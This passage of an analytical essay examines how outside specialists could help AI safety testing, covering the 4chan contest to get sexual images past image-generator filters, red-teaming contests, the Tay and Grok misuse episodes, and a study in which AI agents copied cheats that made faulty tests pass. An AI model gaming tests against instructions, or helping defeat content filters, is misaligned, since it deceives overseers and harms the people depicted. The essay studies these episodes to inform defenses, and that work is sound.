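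A delay could make matters worse for some testers. The Act also creates an offense of possessing or supplying a model adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. As of August 2026 this offense was not yet in force. It has defenses for Britain's intelligence agencies, for its communications regulator, Ofcom, and for people preventing or investigating crime. If ministers bring the offense into force before they authorize testers, a charity that studies these models would have to rely on the last defense and prove in court that it was preventing crime.

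Some members of the House of Lords thought the plan too weak for a different reason. In a March 2026 debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, one speaker objected that the defense was "permission, not obligation". The speaker backed an amendment that would have made companies assess the risk and deal with it within 14 days. Sections 111 and 112 impose no such duty, so a company that would rather not know what its model can do may choose not to apply.

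US federal law also bans such images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of real children. The United States does not seem to have a scheme like Britain's for authorizing testers. Hiring a former detective or a child-protection worker wouldn't give an American company permission, because neither is personally allowed to create or keep the material. The company can still check its training data the way Stanford did and have a recognized organization confirm the matches.

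Even the conversations with invented teenagers carry some legal risk. In written answers to senators, Torney (2025) noted that Google's rules for its AI forbid "misleading activities", which might include posing as a teenager. A company may never enforce such a rule against a child-safety charity, but it could threaten legal action or close the account halfway through a test. An in-house specialist wouldn't face this risk, and companies could easily remove it for outside testers by promising not to act against those who follow agreed rules.

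### The cost to the people who look

This material is hard to look at, even with permission. Under the British plans, a group of experts will help design the tests and support the well-being of the researchers who carry them out, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

Content moderators' experience suggests that the concern is justified. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, who said that viewing violent and sexual material had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't prove that the work caused their illnesses, and testers would probably see far fewer images than moderators. But a tester may also feel responsible for an image because her request produced it.

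Some people do stay in this work for a long time. IWF's *For me, it was always about the mission* features an analyst who stayed for 17 years, and the charity uses the story to recruit others who are "courageous and kind". People who left after six months would probably describe the work differently, so a company shouldn't plan on hiring only people with unusual stamina.

The most obvious way to protect reviewers is to show them less. Hash matching lets a platform remove a known image "without anyone having to see it first", according to the UK Government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026). This helps greatly with training data but not with a model's output, since a newly generated picture won't be on any list. Software can sort new pictures by how likely they are to be illegal, but somebody still has to check the doubtful ones. In 2019, Google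 tested display changes with a working moderation team. Showing images in gray reduced their emotional effect on reviewers, but blurring them completely made the job too difficult.

Limits on hours, rotation between tasks and access to a counselor who knows the work are also sensible precautions, though it's harder to say how much each helps. An employer should arrange them before the first test, because a struggling tester may not want to admit it to the manager who chose her for being tough.

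People who play invented teenagers may never see an illegal picture, but they can spend hours as the target of sexual or cruel messages. Software could take over much of this work. Once a specialist has written the swimmer's lines and marked the replies that should cause alarm, a model can play the girl several hundred times, and people need to read only the conversations that went wrong or that the software couldn't judge. Repeating the conversation would also show how often the chatbot fails with her, which a single long chat can't show. Automating tests for abuse images would spare testers from seeing them, but any images generated would still leave illegal files on the company's computers.

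## Game designers and a contest to defeat image filters

The adults who posed as teenagers wanted companies to fix the faults they found. In the winter of 2023–24, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, amused themselves by looking for faults in image generators. They produced fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, which reached X in January 2024. One post there drew 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours, according to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*.

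### A new contest every day

Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, traced the images to one community on 4chan. The first explicit AI image of Swift appeared there on January 6, eleven days before such images reached Telegram and twelve before they reached X, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) adds that users had competed daily for weeks to get sexual images of famous women past the filters of popular generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator.

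People in the thread stated the aim openly, told others to share whatever worked and wished them luck. They complimented those who succeeded and asked for their wording. Swift was not the most frequent target.

The contestants didn't need to get past a filter, because by then anyone with a good graphics card could run an unfiltered image generator at home. Cristina López G., a Graphika analyst, concluded that the challenge itself attracted them and that "new restrictions are seen as just another obstacle to 'defeat'".

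The challenge was probably only part of the appeal. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model was free to use through Microsoft and needed no special hardware, so someone who only wanted the pictures might have chosen it too. During the 2026 Winter Olympics, 4chan users made fake nudes of at least five female athletes. *Abusing Athletes*, by López G., reports that they were now using models on their own computers, partly because the mainstream ones had become harder to misuse. People who cared only about the challenge would have stayed with the harder filters. The crowd seems to have included both puzzle-solvers and people who wanted the pictures, and tighter filters sent at least some of them elsewhere.

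### What the companies knew and changed

OpenAI said the images had not come from ChatGPT or its interface for developers, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. They could still have come from OpenAI's model inside a Microsoft product. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reports that Microsoft still strengthened its filtering of text requests. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* credits the change to its own reporting on the contest. X blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. 4chan didn't respond to CBS News, and its sitewide rules did not specifically forbid such images of adults.

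Microsoft had received at least two warnings. Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, told GeekWire he reported a weakness in DALL-E 3 to his managers on December 1, 2023. By his account, Microsoft's internal security desk closed the case the same day and suggested he contact OpenAI. He did, heard nothing, and published an open letter, which he deleted after his manager told him Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. Both companies say they investigated and found that his technique did not get past their safeguards. Jones called the Swift images an example of the type of abuse he had feared, though the contestants may not have used the weakness he found. Fortune (2024) reported that he later said people using ChatGPT would not get the same harmful images. The product around the model may therefore have mattered as much as the model.

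The other warning came in late 2023, when Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, found hundreds of 4chan posts linking to Bing's image generator, with more than 100,000 replies in total. These users were making Nazi imagery and other propaganda, not fake nudes, but they were already sharing guides to the same tool. Microsoft had told reporters in October that it was investigating. It therefore had a report of a possible weakness and evidence of an organized crowd more than a month before the first image of Swift appeared in the thread.

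### The contest as a piece of game design

Network analysts, not game designers, found this contest, but a designer would have recognized its parts. Two designers had already compared games to QAnon, an American conspiracy theory whose followers searched for hidden clues. Adrian Hon, lead designer of the puzzle game *Perplex City*, suggested in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* (2020) that followers might simply be having fun. In *QAnon resembles the games I design*, Berkowitz (2021) described a trail of clues used to manipulate the people who follow it. Both were explaining a movement that already existed, so neither shows that a designer could have predicted one.

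The table below pairs the elements of the 4chan contest with the product choices that contributed to them. The product details come from the May 2024 version of Microsoft's help page *What is Image Creator?*, so a few may have been different in January.

| Element of the game | In the contest | Product choice that fed it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear goal | A sexual image of a famous woman | A ban on such images, which made it obvious when somebody had won |
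| Instant feedback | A refusal or a picture after every try | The tool blocked a harmful request automatically and informed the user |
| Cheap retries | Failure cost almost nothing | No fee, no waiting list and 15 fast generations for new users |
| Status | Compliments and requests for the wording | Users typed ordinary text, which others could copy |
| A new challenge daily | Another day's competition | Users could ask for almost any subject, and their fast generations refilled within a day |

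Each of these choices made sense for people who wanted a picture for a birthday card. An ML red teamer would test whether the filter could be beaten. Even before the filter existed, a game designer might also ask how much fun it would be to attack.

The designer Jenova Chen learned how much feedback matters while making *Journey*, a game about crossing a desert. His team let players push each other, expecting them to help one another over rocks. Instead, testers pushed each other into a deadly pit, revived each other and did it again. In *Jenova Chen on morality in games*, he credits a child psychologist with the explanation that players wanted the biggest response they could get, and a dying character gave a loud cry. The team removed the pushing, and players lost interest in hurting each other. Chen used the same principle in a later game, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Jenova Chen explains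 why there’s no teabagging in Sky*.

Microsoft couldn't remove the pictures, because they are the purpose of the tool, but it could have made refusals less useful to someone testing the filter's limits. For example, after a fifth refusal on the same theme, the tool could wait ten minutes before accepting another request. Someone making a birthday card would rarely notice. A determined person would still get through eventually, but most people would find the game dull.

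Microsoft could automatically suspend users for repeated violations. The threads that Media Matters found included warnings about time-outs, so users were already treating the penalty as a rule of the game. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot later began warning users that further violations might lead to suspension, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. Such a warning is fair to someone who broke a rule by accident, but a contestant can also use it to decide when to stop for the day. Nobody seems to have published a test of which approach works better on an image generator.

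### What game companies have measured

Game companies have tested similar ideas on abusive players. In 2012 Riot Games, maker of the team game *League of Legends*, hired Jeffrey Lin as a game designer while he was finishing a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. His team labeled chat from thousands of games a day, according to Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?*. The roughly 1% of players who were consistently abusive produced only about 5% of the abuse. Most of the rest came from ordinary players having a bad day, so banning every troll would have reduced the abuse only slightly.

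Riot then changed the game. In one experiment, the team made chat between opponents optional (Cummings, 2013, *GDC*). Offensive language, obscenity and negative attitudes all fell, while the share of games without any chat stayed at 46% to 47%. This is the most encouraging of Riot's results for an AI company, because players behaved better without talking less.

The team also tried 216 combinations of message, color and timing. A warning that teammates play worse after harassment reduced offensive language by 11% and verbal abuse by 6.2%, but it had a strong effect only in red. A question about who would be the most sportsmanlike increased abuse when it appeared in red. These results need caution because about 11 of 216 combinations would pass the usual 5% test of significance by luck alone, and Riot published only a few of its analyses. The improvements were also too small and short-lived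 to change how players generally behaved.

Explaining punishments seems to have worked better. When Riot told banned players only what kind of offense they had committed, 50% avoided further punishment for the next three months. The figure rose to 70% when they also saw the offending chat and the verdict of other players, and to 92% when an automated system gave feedback within five to ten minutes. Riot introduced these methods at different times, and the automated system may have caught milder offenders, so faster feedback may not fully explain the last increase.

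Riot's advice appears to contradict Chen's, since Riot gave people more feedback and Chen gave them none. The advice probably differs because the players wanted different things. An explanation can help a player who lost his temper behave better, but it can help a contestant on 4chan break a rule he already knows. A company could therefore explain the first refusal clearly and say less after each further attempt at the same thing.

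Other companies also report improvements, though mostly from comparing abuse before and after a change. Blizzard began letting *Overwatch* players endorse good teammates in 2018. Within weeks, abusive chat in competitive matches fell by more than 26% in the Americas and 16% in Korea, according to PC Gamer's *Overwatch's endorsement system has cut disruptive behavior by 40 percent*. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) reports a 67% fall in repeat voice-chat offenders after stricter enforcement. Its *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) counts more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties, and reports that repeat offenses fell by 43% in one game and 38% in another. Some offenders may have left or learned to avoid detection, and the number of penalties mainly measures moderation activity.

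*How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025) provides stronger evidence about the cause. The study used data from *Call of Duty* and a statistical method that separates the effect of exposure to abuse from other reasons abusive players might end up together. Exposure made players more likely to be abusive themselves in that match. This supports Riot's early guess that abuse spreads from player to player, and suggests that stopping the first few offenders could prevent more abuse than those offenders would commit.

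Game companies have also found limits to gentle methods. In 2026 Riot Games' */dev* announced that players who used hate speech or threats would lose access to the game itself, not just to chat. Players had complained about seeing such people start another match immediately. But penalties can also punish innocent people. Bradshaw and Jackson (2026), in *Trust, Play, and Platforms*, describe how moderators of *Star Wars Galaxies* banned every player who held counterfeit game money in 2004, including many who had received it innocently. When others protested, the moderators teleported their characters into space. Bradshaw and Jackson conclude that such failures killed the game, which seems too strong, since it stayed open until 2011. An AI company could likewise punish innocent users if it suspended everyone who often triggered a filter, because harmless requests can trigger it too.

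It's uncertain how much of this applies outside games. A 4chan user with a free account at an image generator has much less to lose than a *League of Legends* player who may have spent years building up an account. The methods probably work best on people who misuse a system casually or because others are doing it.

### 5,000 tries and 100,000 tries

Even a good test team has trouble matching a crowd. Suppose that a filter has a fault and that each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it. The probability of finding the fault at least once in *n* tries is:

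P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A team that makes 5,000 tries has a 39% chance of finding it, while a crowd that makes 100,000 tries has a chance above 99.99%. The team would need about 30,000 tries to reach 95%.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but 100,000 tries is plausible for 4chan, given the replies Media Matters counted. That many tries would also be easy to overlook. Microsoft's *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* says Image Creator had made over a billion images by October 2023, so another 100,000 would have added a hundredth of a percent.

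The formula assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others, but real tries are not independent. Five testers with similar training might make 5,000 tries covering only 100 ideas, with 50 variations on each. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, and each idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the team's chance of finding the fault falls from 39% to 1%. A crowd that also made 50 variations on each idea would have 2,000 ideas and an 18% chance. Variety therefore matters as much as numbers, which is a reason to recruit testers from different professions. Software can now make 100,000 tries cheaply, but many of them may be variations on one idea.

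Contestants also help each other by posting their near misses. The next person starts closer to a solution, so the chance of success rises from one try to the next. After the first success, the formula no longer applies at all. If tries were independent, about ten in 100,000 would succeed, but once somebody posts wording that works, nearly everyone who copies it may succeed until the company fixes the fault. In the Swift case, the reported fix came about three weeks after the first image appeared in the thread. A company should therefore measure how soon it would learn of a first success, as well as how rare success is.

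### Contests that help the company

AI companies and researchers have used the same attractions to get people to test AI models. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,200 people attacked chatbots from eight companies. Each had 50 minutes, a list of challenges and a place on a public scoreboard. In 2024 the event worked more like a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who report faults. Nearly 500 participants examined an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel paid for reports that showed a real problem.

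Later contests show what larger groups can achieve. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat a new set of safeguards in eight stages. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, and four people completed every stage. The same year, participants in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. That success rate, about 1 in 30, is far higher than the 1 in 10,000 in the example, although many of the successful attacks probably reused the same ideas.

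Like the contestants on 4chan, these people had a goal, quick feedback and a chance to gain status, but here the company learned what worked. A game designer could help most with the scoring, because players will do whatever earns points. If every success counts equally, they will repeat the easiest one, so the rules should reward new faults and serious ones. A 50-minute limit also favors faults that appear quickly, and is too short to test how a model responds to a week of friendly messages from a romance scammer, or to the swimmer who gradually stops eating.

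Some harms don't suit a public contest. A competition to make sexual images of real women would hurt those women even if the company fixed every fault in its filter, and a competition to make sexual images of children would be a crime.

### The missing case

There seems to be no published case of a game designer finding a failure at an AI company. The nearest example comes from ADL (2023), an American organization that fights antisemitism and other hatred. A games-industry veteran whose children used Roblox, a platform where users make and play games, found that its age filter let disturbing content through to young players and that its moderation was easy to get around. But Roblox is not an AI company, and the veteran started looking as a worried parent.

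The absence is weak evidence of how well designers would do, since AI companies don't seem to recruit them for this work. But it means the argument for hiring them rests on experience in games, and much of that came from people trained in psychology. Lin had studied cognitive neuroscience, and Chen needed a child psychologist to explain his players' behavior. A safety team that wants results like Riot's should look for someone who has run experiments on players, and it would have to let that person change the product.

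## Crowd psychologists and the mass misuse of Tay and Grok

Game designers can change what players gain by misbehaving, but crowd psychologists might have more to say about two well-known failures of public chatbots, in which users could see what others were getting away with. In March 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist abuse within a day of its release. Around New Year 2026, users of the same network, now called X, got Grok to make millions of sexualized images of real people.

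### Tay's first day

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, with the personality of a cheerful young American woman. Within hours it was repeating racist remarks, and then it began producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that before Tay's public release, the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. The team invited the public only once it was comfortable with how people were treating Tay. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a "subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, and conceded that the team had overlooked this kind of attack while preparing for many others.

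Volunteers in a user study usually want to help, and each uses the chatbot separately. The study therefore can't reveal how strangers behave when they compete to show each other what they have made it say.

Experience in China may also have misled Microsoft. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, there in 2014, and millions of young people confided in it about broken hearts and lost jobs, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

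### Nine days of Grok

Anyone on X can mention Grok's account in a reply, and Grok posts its answer, including any image, in the same thread. The Independent reported that on December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company owns X, shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to show that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. They also estimated how many were sexualized, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate.

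| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both estimates used AI models to sort the pictures, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Because the count was so small, sampling error alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the software judged every age correctly.

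CCDH's definition included swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would have counted. The group did not examine the requests or the original photos, or try to judge consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million therefore include some images that harmed nobody. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023, which could raise doubts about its impartiality, but the newspaper's narrower estimate is large enough to establish the scale of the misuse.

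Press reports disagree about another count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* puts it at about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while TechSpot reported thousands every hour. The hourly figure is much more plausible, since 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

Most of the victims were not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that only 6% of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December showed recognizable public figures. About 95% of the messages that mentioned Grok were replies, nearly all under somebody else's post. Under one post, several users in turn asked Grok to degrade or sexualize the same young person, and it complied every time.

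### What X and the regulators did

At first, X responded only with statements. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account announced that "lapses in safeguards" had come to light and that fixes were on the way. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers think, but a spokesperson for X also warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

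On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X let only paying users make images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to block such images wherever they were illegal. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

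By then Britain, India, Malaysia, France, Australia and Brazil were among the countries investigating. Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In June, Canada's privacy regulator found that Grok had broken privacy law, according to *Наказали за адекватность* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

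The limits didn't end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. An AI model flagged possible cases among 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a researcher reviewed each one. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations, or about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and received one. This figure isn't comparable with the 41% or 65% from January, because the researchers used a different definition and had no data from before the limits.

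### Three accounts of crowds

The French writer Gustave Le Bon gave the most famous account of crowd behavior in *The Crowd* (1895). He believed that people in a crowd feel anonymous and powerful, stop thinking for themselves, and catch emotions and ideas from each other as they would a disease. He relied on history and anecdote, and he plainly disliked crowds.

In *Collective Behavior* (1957), the American sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian argued that crowds make up their rules as they go. People in an unfamiliar situation look around to find out what is acceptable. A few act conspicuously, nobody objects, and onlookers take the silence for approval. A norm emerges, and people follow it because they believe in it, are curious, or just want to avoid standing out.

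Stephen Reicher, a British psychologist, studied a 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol. The crowd attacked the police and certain businesses, including a bank, but mostly left homes alone and did not chase the police beyond the district. This selectivity suggests that people had not lost their reason. Reicher concluded that crowd members act on a shared social identity, a sense of being "us", which also limits what they will do.

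| Account | Who joins | What spreads | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion (Le Bon) | Almost anyone exposed to the crowd | Any strong emotion or simple idea | Breaking up the crowd |
| Emergent norms (Turner and Killian) | A mixture of people, many unsure what is allowed | The impression that this is acceptable here | A clear rule or a visible objection, preferably early |
| Social identity (Reicher) | People who feel they belong to the group | Behavior that suits the group's idea of itself | Objections from inside the group, while pressure from outsiders may backfire |

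Tay's case fits Reicher's account best. Microsoft said only a subset of users took part, and press reports at the time traced much of the campaign to 4chan and 8chan, message boards whose users had been posting the same kind of racist provocation for years. XiaoIce is evidence against simple contagion, since it had an enormous audience without a similar takeover in its first two years, although Chinese censorship may also have protected it. Some people probably joined in against Tay only after seeing others succeed, as Turner and Killian would expect, but nobody has published a count of how many came from the boards. The campaign ended because Microsoft switched Tay off, so its ending doesn't help to choose between the theories.

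The Grok episode looks much less like one group's campaign. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, and people prompted Grok in English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) reports that the trend began with famous people, including Musk, and then spread to ordinary users. This order fits an emergent norm. Musk's joke about himself made the request seem harmless, and each public reply then showed onlookers that Grok had complied and that the user had apparently gone unpunished. As in the 4chan contest to defeat image filters, users copied each other's wording, The Quint reported.

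X's handling of complaints can only have strengthened that impression. Deepfake Watch describes an Indian woman, "Nisha", who criticized the trend and then found that a user had made a picture of her in a bikini. X told her that the image broke no rule. When she contacted the user, he asked what anyone could do even if they found him. Fontana and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of X, in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly.

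Reicher's account may explain the choice of victims better. Women made up 81% of the people whom Grok showed in minimal clothing, and the attack on Nisha looks like a group punishing a critic. Smaller groups also seem to have pursued their own interests. Futurism reported that by January 7 some users were having Grok create images of women in swastika bikinis, and that one of their targets was a Holocaust survivor. But a crowd of mostly heterosexual men might choose mostly women without any shared identity, so the evidence for Reicher's account is weaker here than in Tay's case.

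Contagion describes the trend's speed well, and Le Bon stressed the influence of prestigious leaders, which fits Musk. But X has hundreds of millions of users, and most of those who saw the trend evidently didn't join it. A safety team couldn't use Le Bon's theory to predict who would. Musk's influence is also hard to measure, because he posted only two days after the editing feature came out, and on New Year's Eve, when many people were at home with their phones.

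X's warnings did not stop users from making the images in large numbers, but removing most users' access to image generation did. Turner and Killian's theory could explain why the warnings failed, since Grok was still complying in public and people tend to believe what they see. But restricting access would reduce the number of people making images under any of the theories, so its success is not evidence for one over another.

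The users who remained in February and March look like a committed core. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, of whom 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56% of the cases and the nine most active for 20%. In *League of Legends*, by contrast, occasional offenders produced most of the abuse. Closing nine accounts on X might have removed a fifth of the cases, at least until their owners opened new ones. Without figures from January, it's impossible to tell whether the casual users had left or whether a small core had produced much of the abuse all along.

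Theories can easily be made to explain a crowd's behavior afterwards. No crowd psychologist is known to have warned Microsoft or xAI (now SpaceXAI) before either episode, so neither is an example of a specialist seeing what insiders missed.

### Why one conversation is not enough

A tester could have learned from a single conversation that Grok would undress a real person on request, but not how many people would ask once they saw others doing it.

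A simple model of copying shows why this matters. Suppose that 500 people see each image, that one in 400 of them makes a similar request, and that Grok complies with 90% of requests. On average, each image then leads to R new ones:

R = 500 × 1/400 × 0.9 = 1.125

Because R is above 1, the trend grows. After 20 rounds of copying, the number of images per round has grown from one to more than ten. If Grok complied with only 70% of requests, R would be about 0.88 and the trend would die out. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest difference in compliance can determine whether a trend grows or dies out.

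An ML red teamer who tests one conversation at a time measures only the compliance rate. To that tester, 70% and 90% would look like similarly bad failures. The audience's size depends on the product's design, and the share who copy depends on the crowd. If Turner and Killian are right, that share grows as people see more requests succeed, because they become more willing to ask.

X could have nearly eliminated the audience by showing each image only to the person who asked for it. Users could still have posted the images themselves, but that takes an extra step and makes the user more obviously responsible. Privacy would also have hidden the abuse from victims and from researchers such as Fontana and colleagues, who could count cases only because the images were public. A company that makes the images private would need to look for abuse itself.

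### What xAI already knew

xAI can hardly have been unaware that people would ask for these images. Users had already had Grok undress people in photos on X, and it began refusing such requests after a report about them, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. An earlier Grok image generator had lacked most of the industry's usual safeguards, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. In August 2025 the company introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. The company therefore knew about the type of misuse, though it may not have expected so much of it. Musk has denied knowing that Grok was making such material, according to Antipov.

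A former engineer's lawsuit suggests that xAI neglected safety more generally. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that Devin Kim was suing the company. His lawyers filed Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court on June 9, 2026. Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, called AI safety "useless" and fired him on September 15, 2025, the week Kim planned to present safety findings to the leadership. Kim also alleges that most of the safety team left afterwards.

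These are one side's claims. Kim repeated his account at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). A manager from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said at the hearing that she did not know about the firing.

Even if every allegation is true, the lawsuit doesn't show that Kim foresaw the sexual images. His specific warnings were about weapons and racial and political bias. He came closest in December 2024, when, after the release of an image generator, he complained that safety had too little staff and support. His lawyers mention the sexual images only as a later event that proved his general concerns right.

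The company also had a reason to let the trend continue. Conger and colleagues reported that on January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. A crowd psychologist might have told xAI how fast the trend would spread, but a company that welcomed the traffic could have taken the forecast as good news.

### Crowds of AI agents

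Researchers have begun to use the methods of social psychology on AI systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. No person asks for the cheating, so it is not misuse. The study draws on Solomon Asch, who showed in the 1950s that people often agree with a group's obviously wrong answer, and on Robert Cialdini, who studied how people follow what others do. It does not test the three accounts of crowds.

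Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had labeled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". Among those that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

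That comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents may have been more tempted to cheat on some problems, which would produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating by those who read it. Vaid avoided this bias in other experiments by planting cheats in the record. One planted cheat with an "accepted" label raised cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high because telling agents that passing code would be accepted was enough to make many of them cheat.

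Rejecting the cheats only partly discouraged agents from copying them. Even with a line in the record showing that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70%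 compared with 32%).

Vaid favors the explanation that the "accepted" label acts as permission, which is close to Turner and Killian's idea of a norm. But an agent that sees a cheat also learns how to cheat. Among agents working alone, seeing a cheat raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had passed made no difference. So some of the spread is probably ordinary learning. Not every model was susceptible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

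The timing of a warning mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted. X issued its warnings after Grok had publicly complied many thousands of times. The finding may not apply to people, but a psychologist who knew this kind of research would at least have advised X to make Grok refuse first and explain the rules afterwards.

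Influence is harder to establish outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up undesirable behavior from a shared message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have brought together agents inclined to cheat more than it made them so. The same doubt applies to the 4chan users who attacked Tay.

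A company could resolve that doubt by running an experiment before it releases a new product. Volunteers would see a mock social feed in which other users ask an image generator to break a harmless rule, such as a ban on drawing hats. Half of them, chosen at random, would see the generator comply, and the other half would see it refuse. The company would then compare how many people in each group made the same request to get a first estimate of how quickly misuse might spread.

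## Threat assessors and users who may turn violent

A threat assessor has to make a decision about one person who talks about violence and may or may not be moving toward it, whereas a crowd psychologist would ask how many people are likely to copy a request. Psychologists and police officers have long assessed people such as stalkers of politicians and pupils who frighten their classmates. AI companies now make similar decisions about their users, and OpenAI's chief executive has apologized for one the company made in June 2025.

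### How assessors judge a person

Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. In a 1990s study for the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked a prominent American or come close to it. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. A filter that detected only such threats would have missed nearly all of these people.

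Many assessors use a method called structured professional judgment. They work through a fixed list of signs that research has linked to violence and decide which are present and how much each matters in this case. They then judge how urgent the case is and what to do about it. The list helps them avoid overlooking a sign, but they don't add up a score, because a single sign can outweigh all the others.

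One such list is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed. Ten of its 18 items are long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. The other eight are warning behaviors, which tend to appear closer to an attack, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a study that applies the list to the 2018 murders in Pittsburgh. The last column below is a guess at how each might appear to a chatbot company.

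| Warning behavior | Meaning | What the company might see |
|---|---|---|
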